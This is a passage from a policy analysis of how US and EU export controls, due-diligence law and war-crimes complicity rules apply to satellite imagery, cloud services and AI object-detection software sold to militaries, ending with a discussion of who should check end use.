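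Software that did qualify needed a licence for export to every destination except Canada, unless the exporter or recipient was a US government agency. A sale to a British mapping agency or the Israeli military would therefore have gone through the same process as a sale to a Chinese mapping agency. Applicants had to submit detailed technical descriptions, and officials decided case by case. Neither the notice that created the class nor the last extension gives the number of applications or refusals, so it is hard to say whether the control ever stopped a sale.

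### How the control lapsed

Class 0D521 belonged to a series that BIS set up in 2012 for items that seem to offer a significant military or intelligence advantage but have no entry on the control list. An item stays in the series for one year, and BIS can extend that twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked other countries to adopt the same control.

The request went to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 42 states agree by consensus on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. Each member applies the lists through its own law. Agreement matters because a country that restricts exports alone mostly sends buyers to foreign sellers.

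According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the proposal stalled because Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 due to the pandemic, and its talks in 2021 were too limited to deal with it. BIS extended the class in January 2021 and January 2022. The following month Russia, a Wassenaar member, invaded Ukraine, which can't have made consensus easier. Because the discussions are confidential, it isn't publicly known whether Russia or anyone else objected.

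The last extension ran to 6 January 2023. The software then became EAR99 without any announcement, because the class had an expiry date. Another extension would have required a finding by the head of BIS that it served national security or foreign policy, and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

No such notice seems to exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists these temporary items in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. That table still showed the 2023 date in a copy of the regulations checked on 25 June 2026, and it was last amended in January 2022. A big BIS rule of November 2026 amends the same part of the regulations, but it concerns advanced chips and its summary does not mention image software.

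The table can mislead a reader who misses the expiry date, because it still includes the full description of the software. It also still lists an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays, though the epoxy's classification expired in November 2016.

### Rules on military buyers

Since the class lapsed, the rules on buyers and purposes have been the main restriction on this software. Three of them are relevant to targeting.

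The military end-use rule requires a licence for sales to the armed forces of certain countries, or for work that supports their weapons. It covers every item subject to the regulations for Russia and Belarus, but only listed classes of item, which do not include EAR99, for China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela. An American firm that sells an EAR99 labelling tool to an ordinary Chinese army unit may therefore need no licence under this rule, though it may still need one if the unit is on the Entity List.

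A second rule, in force since March 2021, covers military intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. It applies even to EAR99 items. Americans also need a licence to support these bodies in other ways, including by performing a service, even if they export nothing. A unit that picks targets from satellite images would often count as such a body, so the rule probably covers the most direct sales to a Chinese targeting staff.

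The third rule, on long-range missiles and drones, requires a licence for any item that the seller knows will be used to develop, make or operate drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a group of countries that includes China, Iran, Israel and the Gulf monarchies. The rule would cover a detector for such a drone, but not the same detector used by an Israeli or Emirati analyst to choose targets for piloted aircraft.

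In July 2024 BIS proposed to widen the first two rules. The military rule would have covered all items, including EAR99, for the armed forces of every country under a US arms embargo. The proposal would also have added categories for companies that support those forces and for intelligence agencies, both civilian and military. BIS does not appear to have finalized it.

Listing more buyers would help only if sellers recognised them. The Molfar investigators used a false Kazakh company name when they approached Russian resellers, and a military buyer could deceive a software firm in the same way. If the false company raised no warning signs, the seller would not break any of these rules by selling to it.

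### Published data and software

The regulations do not apply to unclassified software and technology that has been published, meaning made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. The main exception is some encryption software.

This exemption goes further than EAR99 status. A company can't freely sell an EAR99 program to Iran or to a firm on the Entity List, but the export regulations let anyone download a public one. The xView dataset and the open versions of YOLO are therefore outside the regulations, even when a Russian drone maker uses them. 0D521 would not have covered even a program with all four features if its developer had put it online for everyone.

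There are good reasons for the exemption. Without it, a researcher might need a government licence to publish a paper's code, which would raise serious free-speech problems in the United States and slow civilian research. Requiring a licence would also achieve little once copies were spreading. But free training software made 0D521 less effective from the start, since a buyer who couldn't get a licence for the American product could build much the same thing from public parts. AI coding assistants have since made that easier.

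Publishers who try to keep their work away from armies may lose the exemption. A licence that forbids passing a dataset to military users could count as a limit on further dissemination, in which case the dataset might no longer be "published" and the regulations would apply to it again. The dataset would probably be classified as EAR99, so few downloads would need an export licence, but the publisher would still have legal duties that it could have avoided by leaving out the restriction.

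### Using software without receiving it

Software leaves the country when a foreign customer downloads it, but if the customer uses it through a browser, the program stays on the seller's server and only the results are sent abroad. BIS has long held that this is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. A company can let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they can't download it and don't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

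Under a 2011 opinion, a cloud provider needs no licence to employ a foreign administrator who might see a customer's controlled files, because any exporter in that situation is the customer.

The reasoning makes sense for rules first written for crates and disks, but the buyer wants to use the software, whether or not it receives a copy. In 2021 a company in Virginia could have run a full 0D521 program on its own servers and let a firm in Shanghai upload images, mark launchers, train the network and read the detections. The company would have needed a licence to sell the Shanghai firm a copy, but not to give it this access, unless another rule barred the firm as a buyer. Downloading the trained detector would have been an export, but the detector would probably have been EAR99.

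The rule on military intelligence covers services, which limits this gap. In May 2025 BIS warned that renting out advanced chips to train a model could require a licence if the provider knew the model was for a military-intelligence body. This requirement also depends on what the provider knows, and cloud providers have promised most customers not to look at their files.

### The chip rule of November 2026

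The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap in another way on 19 November 2026. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos.

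The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. About 760 of these chips would reach the threshold.

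An object detector needs far less. A small team can train one on a few such chips in days, and eight H100s amount to about 1 per cent of the threshold. BIS aimed the rule at companies that train the largest models, citing the use of those models for weapons and cyber-espionage. The rule does not stop a Chinese firm from renting eight chips to find aircraft in satellite images.

The rule also formally removes the regulations' class for AI model weights, which was part of a January 2025 framework that the government never enforced. That class covered only the weights of unpublished models that took millions of times more computation to train than a typical object detector, so it would not have covered such a detector either.

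Data centres that already serve the restricted companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the threshold may change.

### The bills on remote access

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would amend the 2018 export control statute to let the Commerce Department regulate "remote access", as it already can exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is located, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

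The bill would not forbid anything by itself. BIS would have to write rules and keep two congressional committees informed of them. The bill's text is not limited to chips, so BIS could use it for a hosted program that finds launchers in images. BIS would first have to describe that program in a new control, since the old one has lapsed.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, and the Senate then sent it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, also lists this as the latest stage. David McCormick of Pennsylvania introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. If the Senate has not passed the bill when this Congress ends on 3 January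 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The chip rule may have made the bill seem less urgent.

Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in the House in June 2026, and Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need". The bill could help a provider that has noticed something odd in its billing records but fears a lawsuit for disclosing it, though it would do little about one that hasn't looked or doesn't want to lose the customer.

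### Five sales under the rules

Suppose a company in Colorado makes a training program with all four features, and neither its encryption nor anything else in it puts it in another class. One possible customer is a Kenyan mapping firm that counts houses for a census. The other, as the company knows, is a reconnaissance unit of the Chinese army.

| Sale | Status under the EAR | Kenyan mapping firm | Chinese reconnaissance unit |
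|---|---|---|---|
| Full program, June 2021 | 0D521 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Same program without colour adjustment, June 2021 | EAR99 | No licence | Licence needed |
| Full program as a hosted service, June 2021 | No export of the program | No licence | Licence needed for the service |
| Published set of labelled images | Outside the regulations | No licence | No licence to download it |
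| Full program, December 2026 | EAR99 | No licence | Licence needed |

In the first sale, the Colorado company has to describe the program and its customer to BIS and wait for an answer, even though the Kenyan firm has done nothing suspicious. In the second, a programmer has removed one function, so the program no longer falls in the controlled class. It still works with little loss of convenience, because a network can learn to cope with haze if its training examples include some, and the Kenyan firm could adjust the colours in a free image editor.

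The Kenyan firm needs no licence to use the hosted service, which does everything the full program does. The ban on supporting military intelligence applies to the Chinese unit. Both can freely download the published images. A public download page usually doesn't record who its visitors work for, so the publisher would be unlikely to notice the unit.

The 2026 sale gives the same results as the 2021 sale of the reduced program. A sale to the Chinese unit still needs a licence, but the last column assumes that the company knows who is buying. A real unit would probably use a firm like the one in Nairobi, with a website and a believable story about a census. The company would then follow the Kenyan column, and today it would ship the program without telling any official.

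Only in the first row would an official review a transaction with a disguised buyer. BIS can consult the Defense and State departments, and one of them might recognise the Kenyan firm as a front. The company could hardly do that from a website.

But a control of this kind is slow and mostly burdens honest customers. If the company has 500 foreign buyers a year, five of them fronts, and officials recognise two of the fronts, then all 500 buyers wait for a decision so that two can be refused. Those two can still train a detector with free software. Such a control might be worthwhile for a product that foreign buyers can't find or build elsewhere, but 0D521 probably did not describe such a product.

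### The European catch-all

The EU's main export law for civilian items with military uses is Regulation 2021/821. Its control list largely follows Wassenaar's and has no counterpart to 0D521, but the regulation has a catch-all clause for unlisted items. If the buying country or the destination is under an arms embargo, an exporter needs a licence when the national authority tells it that an item is or may be intended for a military end use. An exporter that already knows of such a use must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

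For unlisted software, the EU rule is broader than the US rule in one respect, since it covers any item for any embargoed country, while the US rule for China covers only listed classes. The EU rule also lets the authority write to one exporter about one sale, for example when an intelligence service learns that a census firm is a front, without delaying the exporter's other customers. BIS can send similar letters.

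The EU, however, defines military end use more narrowly than the US does. Its definition covers putting an item into military equipment and using certain items to develop, produce or maintain that equipment. The US definition also includes items that support the operation of military equipment. Software built into a missile's guidance system would meet the EU definition. A labelling tool that an analyst uses on an ordinary office computer to prepare a target list might not, even though it has more influence on what the missile hits.

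It is also unclear whether the clause covers China. The regulation's definition of an arms embargo requires a binding Council decision, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, and national authorities may take different views. Exports to Russia face separate EU sanctions. Israel is not under an EU arms embargo, so the clause would not apply to a sale there.

The EU text covers hosted software more broadly than the American opinions do. It treats "making available in electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU as an export. A German company that lets a customer in Shanghai use a listed program through a browser might therefore need a licence, although "making available" could also be read to require that the customer can obtain a copy. National authorities interpret the regulation, and they differ on this point. For unlisted image software,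 the question would arise only if the catch-all applied.

Article 5 of the regulation lets authorities require a licence for exports to any destination, embargoed or not, of unlisted cyber-surveillance tools that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the law of war. But it covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Software for searching intercepted phone calls could qualify if its maker designed it for such surveillance. The definition would be hard to apply to the general cloud storage and transcription that Microsoft sold to Unit 8200, or to a program that finds trucks in satellite images.

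## What suppliers must do under human rights standards and European law

A sale that needs no export licence can still fall short of human rights standards. The main standard is voluntary, and the European Union has written part of it into law for very large companies.

### The UN Guiding Principles

*Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) sets out 31 principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the same year. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, wrote them as the UN's special representative on business and human rights, a post he held from 2005 to 2011. They are not legally binding, but they carry weight because Microsoft and many other companies have publicly accepted them. Davis, Ruggie's former legal adviser, calls them "authoritative guidance" in *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and conflict-affected areas*.

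Due diligence under the principles has four steps, which a company repeats for as long as it does business. A satellite company that sells through resellers would first identify who could be hurt, such as people living near the places its customers order pictures of. It would then change how it sells, perhaps by making resellers name their buyers in a war zone, and give someone the authority to enforce the change. Next it would check whether the change worked, for example by comparing new orders with later strikes. Finally, it would tell the public what it found and did. A small company has the same responsibility as a large one, though it can use simpler methods.

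This responsibility extends to customers. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Due diligence in the downstream value chain* explains that it covers relationships across the whole value chain. A briefing on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website makes the same point in response to business groups that disagree.

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The examples in this table are invented.

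| Involvement | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A labelling firm refuses to pay its workers | Stop, and put the harm right |
| It contributes to the harm | A cloud company builds a system for a unit that it knows is recording a whole population's calls | Stop its own part, press the unit to stop the rest, and help to put the harm right |
| Its product is linked to the harm | A reseller breaks its contract and passes an image to an army, which uses it to shell a village | Press the reseller, try to gain more influence over it, and consider ending the relationship |

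A company whose product is only linked to a harm has no responsibility to compensate the victims, which gives companies a reason to argue that they are only linked. A guide from the United Nations human rights office gives an example of each case. A company contributes to abuse if it gives a government data about internet users that the government uses to prosecute dissidents. The maker of a medical scanner is only linked to abuse if clinics use the scans to abort female foetuses. A broker that sells an army the movements of named people is close to the first example, while a provider of ordinary cloud storage is closer to the second.

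A company linked to a harm can also come to contribute to it. In 2017 the same office advised that this could happen to a bank that knew about the harm and, over time, took no reasonable steps to address it. On that view, whether Microsoft contributed to the surveillance depends partly on what its staff knew. If the engineers who worked with Unit 8200 knew that it would store a whole population's calls on Azure, Microsoft did contribute, and the rights groups that want compensation for Palestinians have a sound argument under the principles.

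A company should leave only as a last resort, and should first consider whether leaving would also harm people. When Planet withheld images of the Middle East, for instance, investigators lost evidence about attacks on civilians.

### Stricter checks in armed conflict

In a report on business in conflict areas, a UN expert group says that companies should respect humanitarian law as well as human rights during a war (United Nations, 2020). The group recommends "heightened" due diligence, in which a company studies the conflict as well as its own effect on people's rights. The company should find out who is fighting and why, and how its presence or products could change the fighting. The group reasons that no business in a war zone is neutral, even if it takes no side.

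For a cloud provider, ordinary due diligence might mean asking a defence ministry what it wants the service for. Heightened due diligence would mean finding out which units use the service, what credible observers accuse those units of, and whether use has increased sharply since the fighting began. The provider should also plan early for how it would withdraw, because a sudden exit could cut off a military hospital as well as a targeting unit.

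The Guiding Principles also advise companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue wherever they operate. In practice, this should mean that lawyers, rather than the public relations department, handle the risk.

### Which companies the EU directive covers

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. The amended version, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It covers companies from outside the EU if their turnover within the EU is above €1.5 billion, whatever their number of employees. In both cases a company must meet the test two years running. A company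 can also be covered through its corporate group, and franchising has separate thresholds.

The directive would almost certainly cover Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Airbus. Planet, Appen and Niantic Spatial are far too small, and Palantir probably earns too little inside the EU. So the directive leaves out most of the specialist firms that sell images, labels and maps.

The European Union's amending law, *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires governments to write the rules into national law by July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. National authorities will be able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is €45 million for a company with turnover of €1.5 billion. The directive also removed the EU-wide rule on when victims can sue, so when they can sue now depends on each country's law.

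The directive's duties resemble those in the Guiding Principles, but it limits how hard a company must look. The company first surveys broadly where harm is most likely and most severe, using only information it can reasonably get, which will normally mean not questioning its business partners. It then examines the worst areas in depth. A company that does this properly and still misses a harm faces no penalty, so a supplier would probably not be penalized for selling to a well-disguised military buyer.

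### How far the directive reaches toward customers

A company must examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and the business partners in its "chain of activities". The chain includes upstream suppliers and the downstream firms that take the product to market.

The upstream half of the chain is broad and includes partners who help design, supply or develop a product or service. The downstream half includes only partners who handle the "distribution, transport and storage of a product" for the company or on its behalf. It does not mention use of the product. An army that buys an image and uses it to aim a missile does not distribute, transport or store the image for the seller, so its conduct falls outside the chain.

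The downstream half does not mention services either, and the omission was deliberate. Recital 26 of the preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), states that the chain should not include downstream partners related to a company's services. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The definition of a business partner suggests otherwise, because it includes anyone to whom the company provides services "pursuant to point (g)", the definition of the chain. But point (g) lists no services to customers, and the phrase is probably left over from an earlier draft.

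The European Commission's original proposal went further. According to an analysis on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it covered the full value chain of a company's established relationships, including downstream, and treated arms like any other product. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to exclude the use of any product or service. During the negotiations, the human rights federation FIDH complained that the European Parliament's version did not explicitly mention product use. The final text is close to the Council's position.

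### The exclusion for export-controlled products

The downstream half also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of a product subject to EU dual-use controls, or to controls on weapons, "once the export of the product is authorised".

Suppose a large German company sells two programs through an agent in Dubai. One is a listed surveillance tool, and the other is an unlisted program that finds vehicles in satellite images. Once the German authorities license the export of the surveillance tool, the company no longer has to examine how its agent distributes it. The image program needs no licence, so this exemption doesn't apply and the company must keep checking the agent's sales of it, even though the surveillance tool is more dangerous.

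Lawmakers reasoned that officials who license an export should already have considered whether the buyer might use it for repression or serious violations of the law of war. The exception avoids repeating that work, but officials decide on the facts at the time, and a war may start a month later. Under the preamble, exporters should use what they learn from due diligence when they comply with export law, which partly addresses this problem. For a civilian product, the exception would not be triggered by a licence under the US export regulations, because it refers to the EU's own dual-use regulation.

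### A cloud service, an image subscription and a labelling contract

Cloud storage is a service, and the customer is its user. "Storage" in the definition means a partner storing the company's product, whereas a cloud company stores the customer's data. A defence ministry that rents cloud services is therefore outside the provider's chain.

A lawyer could still argue that the data centre is part of the provider's own operations, which the directive covers separately from the chain of activities. If a ministry keeps a whole population's phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, the interference with privacy, a right the directive protects, takes place partly on Microsoft's premises. No court can test this argument before the rules apply. It will probably fail, because it would extend cloud providers' duties to almost all their customers, which the lawmakers chose not to do. But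 the argument is stronger for storage than for an airstrike that officers plan elsewhere with the stored data.

An image subscription is harder to classify. A copy of a picture is arguably a product, while access to an online library is a service, and the same subscriber may get both. Either way, a subscriber that only uses the images is outside the chain. A reseller could be inside it if the picture counts as a product and the reseller sells it on the producer's behalf. But a reseller that buys licences and trades for its own profit could argue that it doesn't act on the producer's behalf. So Airbus might have to check some of its agents, but not the armies that buy from them.

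Under the directive, a large company that trains an object detector must look into how its labelling firm treats workers, including their pay and safety, because the firm is an upstream partner that helps to develop the product. The labelling firm would not have to look into its client, even if it were large enough for the directive to apply, because a customer for a service falls outside the chain the directive covers. The directive could therefore protect a refugee in Kenya who transcribes recordings, but not a person whom the finished system wrongly identifies.

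If a ministry did fall inside the chain, it could still withhold classified information, as any partner can. As a last resort, the company would have to suspend the relationship if the law governing the contract allows it. EU countries must make suspension available in contracts under their own law, but a contract under Israeli law, such as Project Nimbus, need not offer it.

### The AI Act and national laws

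The EU's AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems by level of risk, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a company sells the same detector to farmers and armies, the act covers its civilian uses but not an army's use of it to pick targets. Member states kept control of this field because the EU treaties make national security their responsibility.

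Some national laws are stricter than the directive. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, whatever their turnover. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm from their own activities and those of their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Victims can sue. The law does not mention customers, but in 2022 the campaign group Data Rights and two Kenyan organisations used it against Idemia, a French biometrics company, over the digital identity system it had supplied for Kenya's government. The parties settled, so no judge decided whether the duty covers what a government does with a supplier's technology.

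The 2026 amendment lets countries cut back due diligence laws that go further than the directive, so that they match it. It also restricts countries from setting general due diligence duties that differ from the directive's on its core steps, though they may still regulate "specific products, services or situations". A country could probably require checks on cloud services supplied to armed forces at war, but under the preamble a general duty on the whole technology industry would not count as specific.

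### When assisting a war crime is itself a crime

Criminal law applies to small companies as well as large ones, but liability under it is much harder to establish. First, somebody must have committed a war crime. Iran's attacks on US air bases were on military targets, so selling Iran images of those bases may breach sanctions without assisting a war crime. If officers hit the Minab school by mistake, without intending to attack civilians, their suppliers could hardly be accomplices to a war crime either, even though the attack was unlawful.

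The supplier's help must also have had a real effect on the crime. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a substantial effect, but not proof that the crime would have failed without the help. Prosecutors would struggle to show such an effect because they would need to link a supplier's image or server to a particular strike, which nobody has publicly done in the cases described here.

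Lawyers disagree most about what the supplier must have known or intended. Under the older test, the supplier need only know that its help will assist a crime. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying the gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The gas was an ordinary commercial pesticide, and the verdict depended on whether he knew that the camp was killing people with it. The Yugoslav tribunal also applied a knowledge test, under which the supplier did not need to know exactly which crime would follow if it knew that one of several probably would.

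The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, uses different wording and covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. On a strict reading, this excludes almost every commercial seller, since a seller's purpose is to make money. Others argue that someone who delivers goods knowing for certain that they will be used in a crime does intend to facilitate it, whatever the motive. A separate clause covers help to a group with a common criminal purpose, and under that clause knowing the group's intention can be enough. The court can try only individuals, so it cannot prosecute a company itself.

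National courts apply their own law on complicity. France's highest court held in 2021 that someone who knowingly helps commit crimes against humanity is an accomplice even without sharing the perpetrators' aims.

The knowledge test can discourage a supplier from investigating its customers, because it may learn something that exposes it to prosecution. Courts partly correct for this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A purpose test would remove the disincentive, but it would also let a supplier keep serving a customer after finding out. The knowledge test is better, provided that prosecutors give credit to companies that investigate and then stop supplying the customer.

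### The Lundin trial

The fullest test of these rules is the Swedish trial of Ian Lundin, the former chairman of Lundin Oil, and Alex Schneiter, its former chief executive, for complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They allegedly asked the government to put its military in charge of security at an exploration field, according to an AFP report, *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*. Prosecutors link that request to aerial bombing and the killing of civilians. In their 2021 indictment, as reported by ThePrint, they argue that the company knew the army would have to seize the area by force. They also argue that the two men were at least indifferent to how the army fought, which can be enough for intent in Swedish law.

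The trial opened in September 2023, after an investigation that took more than a decade and produced an 80,000-page report. It became the longest trial in Swedish history. In closing, prosecutors described the oil business as intertwined with the conflict and asked for prison sentences, as JusticeInfo reported in *Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*. Hearings ended on 28 May 2026. The Stockholm District Court planned to give judgment on 3 December but needed more time to write it and postponed it to 17 February 2027, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). Both men deny the charges. Their lawyer Per E Samuelson told Johansson (2026), in *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, that anything but full acquittal was unthinkable.

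Sweden does not convict companies of crimes, but prosecutors also want a corporate fine and the confiscation of about 2.4 billion kronor from the company, now called Orrön Energy. If the court agrees, the confiscation would matter more to the boards of other companies than the fine.

The case is quite different from selling data. The executives allegedly asked the army to act for their company's benefit in a place where they worked. Satellite companies and cloud providers usually sell a general product to a customer that already has its own plans. A conviction would therefore pose little threat to these suppliers unless the judges define indifference very broadly. *From Sudan to Stockholm* (2025), published by the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that executives may face criminal liability if they fail to respond adequately to human rights violations. This overstates the law, because a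 poor response becomes a crime only when it amounts to help and the executive has the necessary state of mind.

In April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism because it had paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep its Syrian plant running. The court fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for that charge, and Lafarge and eight co-defendants have appealed (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria*, 2026). The investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity is still open (JusticeInfo, *War and business*). Payments to a banned group are easier to prove than their effect on a massacre. For the same reason, a prosecutor who found that a data company had supplied a sanctioned army would probably charge a breach of sanctions first.

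### Who should check the end use

The argument for making suppliers trace end use is that image sellers can see orders and cloud companies can see usage, while no regulator routinely sees either. Suppliers also profit from the sale and can stop it faster than a court can. The Danish Institute found that some companies already check on their customers, based on interviews for its case studies and a closed roundtable with businesses in October 2022. Companies that agree to an interview, however, are probably more willing than most to make such checks, so the studies show that the checks are possible but not how they would work at a reluctant firm.

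The counterargument is that governments should decide which armies may buy what. They have intelligence services that can recognise a front company, they can bind every seller in the country, and voters can remove them. A company's managers have none of these advantages. If each supplier judged wars for itself, Ukraine's access to satellite images could depend on a few executives' opinions or the strength of a staff protest. The EU's exception for licensed exports follows this reasoning.

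Leaving decisions about sales to governments works well where the government is neutral, but the United States was at war when it asked Planet to withhold images, and Israel wrote the terms that limit Google and Amazon. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility does not depend on whether a state meets its own, and these cases support that rule. Governments should decide who is barred from buying, but suppliers should still be responsible if they keep selling after they learn of serious abuse.

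The privacy objection is stronger for cloud providers than for image sellers, who can study orders without opening anybody's files. Full tracing in a cloud would mean reading what customers store. Suppose a provider has 10,000 government accounts, 20 of which serve serious abuses. To find all 20, it would also have to search the files of the other 9,980 accounts, including those of courts and hospitals. If it examined only its own bills, contracts and emails, and only after a credible outside report, it would open no customer files. But if such reports named 30 accounts, including 10 of the 20 abusive ones, it could find at most those 10.

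The second method is the one a law could reasonably require, although missing half is a real drawback. Microsoft's second review shows that it can work. The method cannot link a recording to a strike, so armed forces and courts must keep the duty to investigate strikes. It would also fail if the supplier had signed away its right to suspend, so a law requiring the method would need to protect that right, as the EU directive partly does for contracts under European law.

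The directive does not yet require even this for customers who use a service. By July 2031, the Commission must report on how the directive is working and consider whether high-risk sectors need their own rules. Until then, a European country that wants such checks would have to require them in a narrow law on particular services.
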